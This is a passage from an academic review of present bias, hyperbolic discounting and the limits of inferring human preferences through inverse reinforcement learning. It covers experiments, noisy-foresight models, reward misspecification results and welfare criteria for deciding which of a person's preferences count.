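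The answers to both kinds of question followed nearly the same pattern. People undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. For real delays, the implied yearly discount fell by 5.6 percentage points with each extra year. For the tasks without delay, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra steps, or 86 per cent as much. A quasi-hyperbolic model fitted to the tasks without delay gave the correct δ of 0.96 but a β of 0.85, although present bias could not have affected the answers.

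A simple error can create this pattern. Suppose someone calculates roughly the right value of the $50 but then moves her answer a fifth of the way towards $25, a safe middle guess.

| Times shrunk | Correct value | Her answer | Correct discount per 12 steps | Discount implied by her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48.00 | $43.40 | 39% | 82% |
| 12 | $30.64 | $29.51 | 39% | 41% |
| 84 | $1.62 | $6.30 | 39% | 26% |

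She appears extremely impatient over one step and quite patient over 84 steps. Her only mistake is that her answers vary too little with the number of steps.

Enke and colleagues give several reasons to think that similar errors affect choices about real delays. Among 500 people who answered both kinds of question, answers to matching questions had a correlation of 0.34. In another experiment, 645 people valued delayed payments, said how sure they were of each valuation and answered some questions twice. When they were certain and consistent, their impatience fell with longer delays by only about a tenth as much as in their other answers. The pattern also became stronger when the researchers wrote the sums or dates as arithmetic problems and limited the time to answer.

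The delayed payments in these experiments were hypothetical, but uncertainty and inconsistency also predicted the hyperbolic pattern among 500 people who could win real food-delivery vouchers. A correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. Even for answers that people felt certain about, the estimated β was 0.87, compared with 0.72 for the rest. Some of that remaining bias could be real, or people may make mistakes without noticing.

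### Evidence for present bias that remains

Enke and colleagues do not attribute present bias over money entirely to error. They compared choices over intervals of the same length that started either immediately or four to six months later. The implied yearly discount was about 4 percentage points lower when both payments were in the future. In the tasks without delay, the corresponding change went in the opposite direction. The effect with real delays was also unrelated to how uncertain people felt.

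This comparison is more reliable because insensitivity to the length of a delay affects both choices about equally. It also suggests a much smaller present bias than the shape of the whole curve does. Thaler's survey, in which yearly discount rates fell as delays grew longer, provides the less reliable kind of evidence. Even the more reliable comparison uses answers given on a single day, and Halevy found that such answers poorly predict who will keep to their plans.

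Answers about delayed money predict saving, exercise and other real behaviour despite containing so much error. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, suggest two possible reasons. The answers may contain some information about real time preferences, or people may use the same rough methods in daily life as in the experiment. In the second case, an observer could predict someone's savings well from a fitted discount function that does not describe how much she cares about the future.

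Enke and colleagues expect that choices about consumption may be equally hard to evaluate, but they did not test this, so it is unclear how far the findings extend beyond money. Augenblick and Rabin's estimate of β does not depend on the shape of a curve over long delays, so the errors in the shrinking tasks do not directly undermine it.

### Patient agents with noisy foresight

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows that a perfectly patient agent can behave like a hyperbolic discounter because it cannot foresee the future clearly. The paper compares the agent to a driver who cares about the damage a pothole could do, but who thinks a distant pothole is small and realises too late that it is large.

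Suppose that an agent wants to estimate the utility u of an event t periods away. It knows from experience that events of this kind have utilities with a mean of μ and a variance of σᵤ². When the agent imagines the event, it gets an unbiased but noisy impression

s = u + ε,

where the noise ε has a mean of zero. Gabaix and Laibson assume that the variance of ε grows in proportion to the delay, so that it equals σ²t. If the utilities and the noise are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives the estimate

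μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = σᵤ²/(σᵤ² + σ²t).

D(t) is the share of the variation in the agent's impressions that comes from real differences between events. Dividing the top and bottom by σᵤ² gives

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ²/σᵤ².

The average impression of an event equals its true utility u, so if μ is zero, the average estimate is u/(1 + αt). This is the hyperbolic discount function with α in place of k. The agent reduces its estimate of a distant event because its impression of that event is less reliable, not because it cares less about the event.

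In the donut example with α = 1, the patient agent's average estimate of the cafe meal is 24/6 = 4 at the start of the direct road and 24/3 = 8 at D2's door, where it knows that the donut is worth 10. The naive agent has the same valuations, so the patient agent also tends to go in. If it could foresee the meal's value accurately, it would walk on.

The hyperbolic shape depends on how the noise grows. If the variance were proportional to γ^(−t) − 1, the agent would appear to discount exponentially. The result also depends on μ being zero. If events of this kind are usually worth 1 and a particular one is worth only 0.5, the agent's average estimate is higher when the event is further in the future. An ordinary discounter would never value a pleasant event more because it was later.

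Gabaix and Laibson also consider a social scientist who fits a model of noisy choice with an unknown discount function to this agent's decisions. They prove that, with enough data, the scientist recovers the right utilities, up to the usual choice of scale and zero point. The scientist also infers a discount function of 1/(1 + αt), and the model fits perfectly even though the agent does not discount at all.

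Forecasts and commitments would not help the scientist distinguish this agent from a naive hyperbolic discounter. Both expect to follow their plans, and neither would pay to remove an option. Reliable demand for commitment is therefore evidence that poor foresight alone does not explain an agent's choices.

Experience and information are more useful for telling the two apart. Gabaix and Laibson predict that people will seem more patient about familiar choices and when they have more time to think. They cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a similar task that resembled foraging. In another study they cite, teaching older workers about the gains from delaying their Social Security benefits raised their labour supply by four percentage points over the following year.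 This second result is weaker evidence, because information about the gains could also persuade an impatient person who had underestimated them.

Enke and colleagues point out that the model does not directly explain the shrinking tasks, because it attributes the noise to distance in time. It could explain them if the noise instead grew with the number of steps in a calculation. Enke and colleagues find some support for this, since people's uncertainty and the spread of their answers both increase with the number of steps. Gabaix and Laibson expect noisy foresight to exist alongside present bias and ordinary discounting.

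### What an observer should infer from the curve

If the discount curve reflects error, an observer cannot treat its parameters as fixed features of a person's preferences. An estimate of k from unfamiliar choices may be far too high for familiar ones, and it may fall when someone explains the options more clearly. An observer who treats k as a preference will not expect either change.

The two explanations also call for different help at D2's door. An accurate description of the cafe meal would help a patient agent with poor foresight, but would make no difference to a present-biased agent that already knew how good the meal was. Closing D2 in advance would get both agents to the cafe. The sophisticated agent would pay to have it closed, but the patient agent would see only the loss of an option.

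An observer who uses Bayes' rule could add agents with noisy foresight to the list of candidates, but their walks past the donut shops would not distinguish them from naive agents with the same weights. Seeing the same person choose after many visits to the cafe would be more informative. If she still plans to go there but stops at D2, poor foresight becomes a less likely explanation. Similarly, Augenblick and Rabin's participants became familiar with the transcription tasks over seven weeks, so their preference for postponing work is harder to attribute to misjudging how unpleasant it would be.

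## Assuming the wrong planner, or learning it from data

A naive hyperbolic discounter and a patient agent with noisy foresight may both stop at D2. To infer what either wants, an observer has to assume something about how the agent plans, and that assumption may be wrong. The observer can reduce this risk by learning both the planner and the utilities from the agent's behaviour.

### What a wrong assumption costs

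Nobody can check the utilities inferred from a real person's behaviour against the true ones, so in *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated agents whose utilities they knew. They took the rule an optimal planner uses to value its actions and changed one part of it at a time. Some of the resulting agents made random errors, some were too optimistic about chance events, and some looked only a few steps ahead.

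The agents acted in 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The observer considered 64 possible reward functions and used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. An observer who ignores the behaviour gives each function a probability of 1/64 and scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

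Observers who treated a biased agent as softmax-optimal sometimes did worse than if they had ignored its behaviour. In the earlier donut walk example with two hypotheses, for instance, an observer who overlooked discounting started at even odds, with a log loss of 0.69. After the agent walked to D2 five times, the odds were about 1,100 to 1 against the true hypothesis, and the log loss was 7.0.

The observer often did much better by assuming the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. Suppose a naive agent has k = 1 and the cafe is worth 24. An observer who assumes k = 2 infers from the walk to D2 that the cafe is worth between 22 and 50, a range that includes the true value. One who assumes k = 0.5 infers a value between 17.5 and 20, which is too low, but still concludes correctly that the cafe is worth more than a donut.

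Chan and colleagues tested agents with two similar biases, discounting too steeply and ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps. An observer who mistook either bias for the other also inferred the rewards better than one who assumed softmax-optimal planning.

### How a bias can reveal more than optimal behaviour

Chan and colleagues found that almost every bias could make an agent's behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, provided the observer knew the bias exactly. The only exception was a bias modelled on loss aversion. They had expected observers to learn most from rational agents. A biased agent may behave differently under each reward function, whereas an optimal agent often behaves identically under many of them, so an observer cannot tell which one is correct.

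Suppose a donut is worth 10 and the cafe is equally likely to be worth 5, 15, 25 or 35. An optimal planner with γ = 0.9 goes to D1 if the cafe is worth 5 and otherwise goes to the cafe. A naive agent with k = 1 goes to D1 if the cafe is worth 5 or 15, stops at D2 if it is worth 25, and reaches the cafe only if it is worth 35. Watching the naive agent therefore narrows the cafe's value to at most two possibilities, compared with usually three for the optimal planner. The average log loss in inferring the cafe's value is 0.35 for the naive agent and 0.82 for the optimal planner.

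Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. The driver wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars while keeping its speed up. It plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The observer knows how far ahead the driver plans and tries to infer which of four weights the driver gives to speed.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
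|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

An observer who ignored the driving would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the driver with the longest horizon reveals almost nothing about the weight it gives to speed. It merges between the two cars whatever that weight is. The other two drivers merge if they give speed a low weight, but go off the road to overtake the car in front if the weight is high enough. The log losses are almost exactly what one would expect if the three-step driver overtakes at two of the four weights and the five-step driver at only one.

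A second inference method searched for the single set of weights that best fitted the driving. For the seven-step driver, the inferred weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.350 to the true ones, even though the search had started from the true weights. A similarity of 1 means the same relative weights, and 0 means unrelated weights. For the three-step driver, the similarity was 0.999.

Planning with the weights inferred from the seven-step driver still scored 0.856, on a scale where 1 is the best possible drive and 0 is going straight ahead at constant speed. An observer who tested these weights only on this stretch of road might not notice how wrong they were.

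The observer has to know a bias precisely to benefit from it in this way. If k is unknown, a stop at D2 shows only that the cafe is worth more than 15. Chan and colleagues also compared optimal behaviour with each bias at its most informative strength, and real people's biases may be less informative.

### A hyperbolic discounter that never changes its mind

One of the simulated biases is called hyperbolic discounting, but the formula does not produce the preference reversals that usually go with that name. The agent values an action at

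V = (r + V′)/(1 + kV′),

where r is the immediate reward and V′ is the value of the state that follows. Suppose that the only reward is r and that it lies n steps away. Applying the formula n times gives

V = r/(1 + nkr), or 1/V = 1/r + nk.

Delaying two rewards by m more steps adds mk to 1/V for both, so their ranking cannot change. For example, an agent with k = 0.01 values $100 now at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 52.4. If both are delayed by thirty more days, the values fall to 3.23 and 3.13. The agent prefers the $100 in both cases, whereas the standard hyperbolic discounter would switch to the $110.

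The formula also discounts larger rewards more steeply. *Discounting of reward sequences* (Zarr, Alexander and Brown, 2014) describes the original version, which corrects this by dividing kV′ by the size of the reward the agent expects. If each option has its own correction, a single reward is worth r/(1 + nk), as in ordinary hyperbolic discounting, and reversals are possible again. If both options share one correction, the ranking still never changes.

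Even the corrected formula generally fitted people's choices less well than the usual method of discounting each reward separately and adding up the results. Zarr and colleagues compared the two using 25 people's choices between immediate sums and hypothetical series of three $1,000 payments.

The simulations of hyperbolic discounting in *Human irrationality* are therefore evidence about a form of impatience, not about time inconsistency. The agents with short horizons are more relevant, because they can change their ranking of two rewards as time passes. They give a reward no weight while it is beyond their horizon and full weight once it is within it.

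### How small an error can matter

Simulations cover only the biases and environments that researchers choose. Skalse and Abate ask more generally which mistakes about the planner an observer can safely make. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that an observer who assumes softmax choice is sure to infer a reward function with the correct optimal policies only if, in every situation, the person is most likely to choose the best action and sometimes chooses each of the others.

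Many kinds of random error meet this condition, but present bias can violate it. At D2's door, a naive agent usually chooses the donut even though the cafe is worth much more to it. An observer who assumes the softmax model and wants to rank all policies correctly, not just find the best ones, can be wrong only about α.

The observer must also know the discount factor, γ. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that any error in γ removes the guarantee of finding exactly the optimal policies, but supposes that a nearly correct γ would lead to nearly correct conclusions. But a year later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proved that the inferred reward function may be almost unrelated to the true one, however small the error in γ.

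The reason is a loan like the one in the gym example. Suppose a person has γ = 0.95 but the observer assumes 0.96. The observer could add a reward of 1,000 for entering some state and subtract 1,000/0.96, or about 1,042, for leaving it one step later. At γ = 0.96 these changes cancel, so they do not affect how well the reward function fits. At γ = 0.95 they make entering the state look about 10.4 units better than it is. A larger loan would increase the error, which can be made arbitrarily large.

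*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* leaves open whether the same is true of hyperbolic discounting. The gym loan suggests it is, because a loan that cancels out under one weight on the next step no longer does so if that weight changes.

An observer can exclude implausibly large loans by restricting which reward functions they consider. In the extreme case where only one transition has any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best. But the restriction helps only if the true reward function satisfies it.

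A small error in the observed choice frequencies can also reverse the inferred preference. An agent with α = 1 that prefers a donut to the cafe by 0.01 chooses the donut 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time. Confusing the two does little harm if the agent's preference is weak, but an agent with a strong preference and very noisy choices could produce the same frequencies.

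*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that there is still little research on how misspecified a model of behaviour can be before inference becomes unreliable. According to the paper, misspecification can be reduced either by building more realistic models by hand or by learning a model from data.

### When plans outlast the record

Even a large dataset may not reveal the right planner. Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet services have many short records of different people but few long records of the same person. A short record of someone carrying out a long-term plan may show only the unpleasant part.

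Time inconsistency is especially hard to detect from short records of different people. Suppose 60 per cent of one group of gym members plan to exercise next week, and 40 per cent of a second, similar group exercise that week. The proportion who plan to exercise but don't could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. It is 20 per cent if everyone who exercised had planned to, and 60 per cent if none of the people who planned to exercise did so and everyone else did.

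Some services follow the same people for years but mainly record what they do online. A service might record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam she passes or the internship she gets as a result. A model fitted to this record could easily treat reading the notes as her goal.

Even a complete record of a person's choices may not reveal what they value. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment were available, perhaps because he denies the health risks or is convinced that he would relapse. Changing his options might therefore not reveal whether he values smoking. People may still judge that he doesn't, but they rely on their experience of addiction to do so.

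### Any reward function can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) turn this difficulty into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They suppose that an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce this behaviour, without assuming anything about either.

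If the type of planner is unknown, every reward function fits the person's behaviour. For any behaviour, there is a planner that always produces it regardless of the reward function, so that planner can be paired with any rewards. Watching the person in new environments can often resolve the ambiguity described in earlier sections, where the observer knows the type of planner. It doesn't help here, because a planner that ignores rewards can reproduce the new behaviour too.

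This would matter a great deal to an assistant. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't let an observer rule out all contrived ones, such as a planner that ignores rewards, because Armstrong and Mindermann describe three contrived explanations that are also simple. The table compares these three with the ordinary explanation and its mirror image, using the example of a woman who always buys a gym membership and then goes home without exercising. The last column ignores discounting, and the greedy and anti-greedy rows count only the steps at which she has a choice.

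| Explanation | How she chooses | Her rewards | Best plan for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | As a naive hyperbolic discounter | −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits | Join and exercise |
| Indifferent | Buys and goes home whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | All plans are equally good |
| Greedy | Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for buying, 1 for going home from the gym, 0 for the alternatives | Join and go home |
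| Anti-greedy | Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for buying, −1 for going home from the gym, 0 for the alternatives | Never join |
| Mirror image | As a naive hyperbolic discounter who seeks the lowest total | 1 for buying, 16 for exercising, −30 for the benefits | Join and go home |

All five explanations predict her behaviour perfectly. The mirror image reverses both the rewards and the aim, so the two changes cancel. An assistant that accepted the mirror image would recommend the plan that is worst for her under the ordinary explanation.

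### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something in a given programming language. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any explanation that fits contains the behaviour, because applying its planner to its rewards produces it. This takes only a short piece of code.
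2. Once a program has the behaviour, a little more code turns it into the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy explanation. For example, the greedy one needs a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a rule for picking the largest reward.
3. The contrived explanations are therefore never much longer than the simplest explanation of any kind.

Suppose the simplest explanation takes 10,000 bits and the extra code takes 50. Each contrived explanation then takes at most 10,050 bits. The true explanation could still be shorter than these, by as much as 50 bits if it is the simplest. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a 50-bit advantage would make the true explanation about a million billion times as probable as each contrived one.

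The argument that simplicity favours the contrived explanations also requires the true explanation to be considerably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give several reasons. A realistic account of human biases needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds. And nobody has found a simple way to separate people's wants from their biases, despite a long search.

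These reasons are not conclusive. The details about chocolate and wine affect what people do, so any program that reproduces their behaviour has to contain those details in some form. Labelling them as biases adds information, but a program that generates behaviour from wants and biases could still be the shortest. Researchers may have failed to find a simple method only because the search is hard. But a brain may not be divided into a planner and a reward function, in which case the shortest account of its behaviour may not separate them.

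The mirror-image argument is stronger because it does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs of the rewards and the planner takes very little code, so the two explanations always have nearly the same length. Even if the ordinary explanation were five bits shorter, the observer would consider it only 32 times as probable as the one with the opposite rewards.

### The choice of language

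The length of a program depends on its language. Changing the language alters all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in some languages, the true explanation of a person's behaviour would be the single digit 0 and every alternative would be extremely long. Their result applies to languages they call reasonable, in which a few basic operations are short, such as applying a planner to a reward function, reversing signs and picking the action with the largest reward.

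Ordinary programming languages meet this requirement, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. A language could have short words for hunger, temptation and present bias, which would make the ordinary explanation of the gym visits much shorter than in a general-purpose language. But the contrived explanations could still reuse the ordinary explanation's description of the behaviour, so they might not be much longer. To rule them out, the language would have to be designed so that they need long descriptions. Its designer would then be relying on prior beliefs about people as well as simplicity.

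The choice of language matters particularly for the mirror image. The ordinary explanation is slightly shorter if the language's built-in search looks for the largest total, and the mirror image is slightly shorter if it looks for the smallest. A preference for short programs gives no reason to choose one kind of search over the other.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs does not exclude the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the behaviour. Requiring a simple reward function favours the indifferent explanation, whose rewards are all zero, and requiring a simple planner favours the greedy one. An observer could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that someone could meet this requirement by using different contrived explanations in different situations.

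The argument also assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls in a poker game. She may want to win money and think her cards are better than Bob's, or she may want Bob to win and think, from his confidence, that his cards are better. She calls in both cases, but her calculation differs. An observer who could examine that calculation might learn what she wants, if they could tell which parts represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

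Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's wants and mistakes.

### Learning the planner with extra assumptions

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well an observer can learn a planner under a few such assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This alone does not exclude the mirror image, so they also assumed either that the observer already knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person plans close to optimally.

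The researchers used simulated agents on grids of 14 by 14 squares, with walls and seven squares that carried positive or negative rewards. The observer modelled the planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and gives the probability of each move. When the observer knew the rewards in 7,000 tasks, it trained the network on them. It then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards in 1,000 other tasks until the network's moves matched the agent's.

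For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or softmax planner, then used it to infer rewards from the agents' behaviour. The table shows the true reward an optimal planner would earn by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Simulated agent | Optimality assumed | Softmax assumed | Planner learned from known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
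| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 |
| Optimal with softmax noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Naive with softmax noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 |
| Sophisticated with softmax noise | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 |

For noisy naive agents, learning the planner gave a score of 98.5 per cent. Assuming a softmax planner, which allowed for the noise but not the present bias, gave 77.3 per cent, and assuming an optimal planner, which allowed for neither, gave 52.8 per cent.

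Without noise, assuming optimality worked almost as well for naive agents as for optimal ones. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals that square's location. An optimal planner can then go there and stay, without knowing exactly what the other squares are worth. Temptation prevents the agent from revealing the best square only if it stops the agent on the way, as at D2. Most of the shortfall from 100 per cent came from the network, since the score was only 87.3 per cent even when the agent was optimal.

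Shah and colleagues measured this loss by replacing the network with an exact calculation that also assumed optimality. The score rose to 98.1 per cent for optimal agents and 96.1 per cent for naive ones, higher than the scores from learning the planner. They concluded that the network's errors outweighed the benefit of learning. This holds for agents without noise, but for noisy naive agents the exact calculation scored only 47.7 per cent.

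When no rewards were known, the observer first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards to fit the agent's behaviour. Averaged over the study's twelve types of agent, two versions of this method scored 85.0 and 86.4 per cent, compared with 79.7 per cent for the softmax assumption and 89.5 per cent for learning from known rewards.

Without the initial training, the average scores were −3.9 and 2.6 per cent, so the inferred rewards were practically useless. Yet the version that scored 2.6 per cent best predicted what the agents would do when the walls moved. For naive agents without noise, it predicted 71 per cent of moves correctly, compared with about 60 per cent for the other methods that used a network. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this problem, in which an observer can find a planner and rewards that predict behaviour well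 even though the rewards are wrong.

The scores were obtained with planning networks from 2019, and a more accurate network could reduce the loss that Shah and colleagues found. Extra assumptions would still be needed, because the contrived explanations fit the behaviour perfectly.

In their 2026 study of road crossing and overtaking, Kim and colleagues learned one part of the planner, the horizon, from real behaviour. They considered only a limited set of planners, which rules out explaining the same behaviour with the opposite rewards and a planner that minimises them. But nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the researchers could test their predictions of what participants did but not their conclusions about what participants wanted.

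Learning from known rewards would be hard to apply to real people for the same reason. To learn how someone plans from her donut walks, an observer would first have to know how much she values the donut and the cafe. The observer could use simpler tasks where it is clearer what she wants, but she may plan differently in those tasks. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

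## Which of the agent's preferences should count

An observer who knows an agent's utilities, β, δ and type of planner can predict every choice the agent will make, but may still not know what would be best for the agent, because it ranks the same outcomes differently at different times.

Suppose an agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 can choose an indulgence that brings a utility of 10 today and −15 tomorrow. Today the agent compares 10 with 15/2 = 7.5, so it indulges. Yesterday it compared 10/2 = 5 with 7.5, so it wanted to refuse. An assistant able to remove the indulgence yesterday would have had to decide whether doing so would help. More precise knowledge of the utilities would not have settled this, because the agent assigns the same utilities, 10 and −15, on both days.

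### The long-run view

A common answer is to treat present bias as an error and set β to 1. The indulgence then has a total value of 10 − 15 = −5, so the agent is better off refusing. Ericson and Laibson report that economists defend this view by arguing that the long-run preferences are the persistent ones. An agent with quasi-hyperbolic weights wants to refuse whether it considers the choice a day, a month or a year ahead, and changes its mind only on the day itself.

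But all the earlier selves judge from a distance, so they may agree only because none of them feels the pull of the pleasure. Asking the agent which of its choices it would rather follow doesn't help. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that the agent would have to answer before the day in question, so its answer would be one more choice made from a distance. Ericson and Laibson prefer "present focus" to "present bias" because "bias" implies in advance that the behaviour is a mistake. Correcting the behaviour is easy to defend if it comes from errors in calculation, as some of the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money seems to, but harder if the person really does care more about the present.

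A hyperbolic discounter has no β to set to 1. With k = 1, the agent takes the indulgence on the day, is indifferent one day ahead and refuses it any earlier. From far enough away, it gives the two days almost equal weight. Using the agent's most distant preferences therefore removes all of its impatience. This is a much larger correction than setting β to 1, which removes only the extra penalty on everything that is not immediate.

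The long-run view also differs from resolute planning, in which the agent sticks to its first plan. If the agent doesn't think about the indulgence until the day itself, its first plan is to indulge.

### Counting every self

Another answer is to treat the agent's selves at different times like separate people. A change is then an improvement only if at least one self gains and none loses, which economists call the multi-self Pareto criterion. Removing the indulgence would benefit yesterday's and tomorrow's selves but harm today's, and providing it would do the reverse, so neither is an improvement.

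We can use this approach to criticise some behaviour without deciding which self is right. In an earlier example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a naive person passes up a free task with a later reward of 1 and ends up with a loss of 1 and no reward. If the reward for the free task would have arrived after the last period, every self prefers that task. Sarver notes that in extreme cases of procrastination, the selves can also all agree that acting in the first period is better than acting in the last.

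The weakness of the approach is how it treats the past. Economists usually assume that each self cares only about the present and the future. Tomorrow's self then objects to any indulgence today that leaves it even slightly worse off, because the pleasure is already over. Bernheim and Rangel point out that, under this assumption, saving everything for the last day always counts as optimal, even for an agent with no present bias. They add that the assumption cannot be tested by observing choices, since nobody can choose their past consumption.

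### Respecting only choices that no frame reverses

Bernheim and Rangel base their own rule on choices alone. They distinguish the options from the frame, which is any feature of the situation that may affect a choice but is not part of what the person gets. They count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the frame.

Some researchers treat the date of a choice as part of the frame, meaning the circumstances in which the agent chooses, rather than as part of the option. Their argument concerns a planner who chooses on the agent's behalf. A red car is still red if the planner picks it, so the planner can ask which colour the agent would choose. But the planner cannot provide an indulgence that the agent chooses herself on the day. If the date were part of the option, none of her choices would give the planner any guidance.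 Once the date belongs to the frame, however, she takes the indulgence in one frame and refuses it in another, so a rule that requires her choices to agree across frames cannot rank taking it against refusing it.

The rule's main attraction is that it never ranks another available option above the one the person chose. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs of options, and that the rule never ranks options in a circle.

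However, the rule often gives no verdict, especially over long periods. Suppose that, with periods of one day, β = 0.95 and δ = 1, and someone can have 1 unit of utility now or a larger amount in 30 days. If she can commit herself, she prefers to wait for anything above 1.05 units. The rule ranks waiting higher only if the amount is above about 4.7 units, or about 135 million for a delay of a year. This is because she might get an offer each day to take a smaller reward immediately, worth slightly more than 95 per cent of what she would get by waiting another day. Every later self would accept. If she foresees this, she takes the 1 unit now, and the rule gives no verdict if she does so in even one frame.

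Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an observer to leave out some choices, for example those in which the person misunderstood her options. Without exclusions, an observer applying the rule cannot fault even the naive person who paid 1 for nothing, because she chose that outcome step by step while a better one was available. The observer could exclude her choices because she wrongly expected to act in the second period.

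They also consider counting only decisions that settle everything at once, not those made in stages. They prove that the best plan for someone dividing her wealth over time is then the one she prefers at the start. This is close to the long-run view if the first period is short. The result depends on which selves can compare two plans. A later self can choose between two plans only if they are identical up to that point.

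Suppose the agent could also refuse the indulgence by giving up 0.1 units of utility yesterday. Only yesterday's self could choose between this option and indulging, and it would refuse. Under the narrower rule, refusing at a loss is therefore better than indulging, and refusing without a loss is better than refusing at a loss. Yet the rule doesn't rank refusing without a loss against indulging, because today's self can choose between those two. Oddly, the rule here favours refusing over indulging only when refusing loses utility.

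### Trusting the moment

The remaining view is that the agent's preference in the moment should decide, so the agent should have the indulgence. Bernheim and Rangel describe the best argument for this view without endorsing it. The argument is that people may properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them and judge it too intellectually from a distance, in which case the agent's earlier refusal would be the mistake.

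However, if a self has authority because it is close to an experience, then tomorrow's self is the best judge of the indulgence's bad effects, and today's self gives those effects only half their weight. Commitments cause a further problem, because if authority always belongs to the self that is choosing, today's self is as entitled to break a commitment as yesterday's self was to make it.

### Where the verdicts part

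The next table applies the four views to an indulgence worth 10 today, with three possible losses tomorrow. It assumes that each self ignores the past, and it uses Bernheim and Rangel's rule without exclusions.

| Cost tomorrow | Choice in advance | Choice on the day | Long-run view | Every self counts | Bernheim and Rangel | The moment decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Take | Take | Take | No verdict | Take | Take |
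| 15 | Refuse | Take | Refuse | No verdict | No verdict | Take |
| 25 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The long-run view and the in-the-moment view disagree only when the cost is between 10 and 10/β, which is 20 for this agent. With β = 0.83, the estimate from Augenblick and Rabin's experiment on unpleasant tasks, they would disagree only for costs between 10 and about 12. When present bias is mild, then, the two views disagree about a single choice only over a narrow range of costs, though the effects of repeated choices can still add up to a lot.

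A conclusion of "no verdict" leaves open what an assistant should do. If the assistant leaves things as they are, the agent indulges, which is the outcome favoured by those who trust the agent's preferences in the moment. But if the agent has already locked the indulgence away, leaving things as they are keeps the agent from indulging.

### The diner and the smoker

A diner plans to skip dessert but orders one, enjoys it and is glad the next day that she had it. Her choice conflicts with her plan but agrees with her later judgement. If an observer sides with the wrong preference, she misses one dessert at most.

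A smoker who plans to quit and regrets every cigarette is a harder case. Her plans and her regret are evidence that she prefers not to smoke, but she has chosen to smoke thousands of times. An analyst has to either overrule almost all her choices about smoking or dismiss a wish she has held for years.

Smoking also changes the smoker's utilities. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) notes that formal models of addiction include the effect of past consumption on a person's later enjoyment, both with and without the substance. Suppose a cigarette is worth 10 to the smoker, but 8 of that is relief from a craving that earlier cigarettes caused. If she had never started, a cigarette would be worth 2 to her, and with a harm of 15 tomorrow and β = 1/2, she would refuse it at any time. Setting β to 1 removes her present bias, but it doesn't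 determine whether an observer should use the utilities she has as a smoker or those she would have after quitting.

Bernheim and Rangel give a reason other than regret to side with an addict's plans. They cite evidence from neuroscience that repeated use of an addictive substance disrupts a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. When those cues are present, the addict chooses based on a faulty forecast, so Bernheim and Rangel would rely on choices the addict makes in other conditions, such as advance commitments. This reason extends to the diner only with similar evidence about desserts. It also would not apply to a smoker who correctly forecasts how much she will enjoy a cigarette and simply wants it now.

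### Evidence for taking a side

An observer cannot separate what people want from how they plan by looking at behaviour alone, and so needs some normative assumption. Several kinds of evidence might support one.

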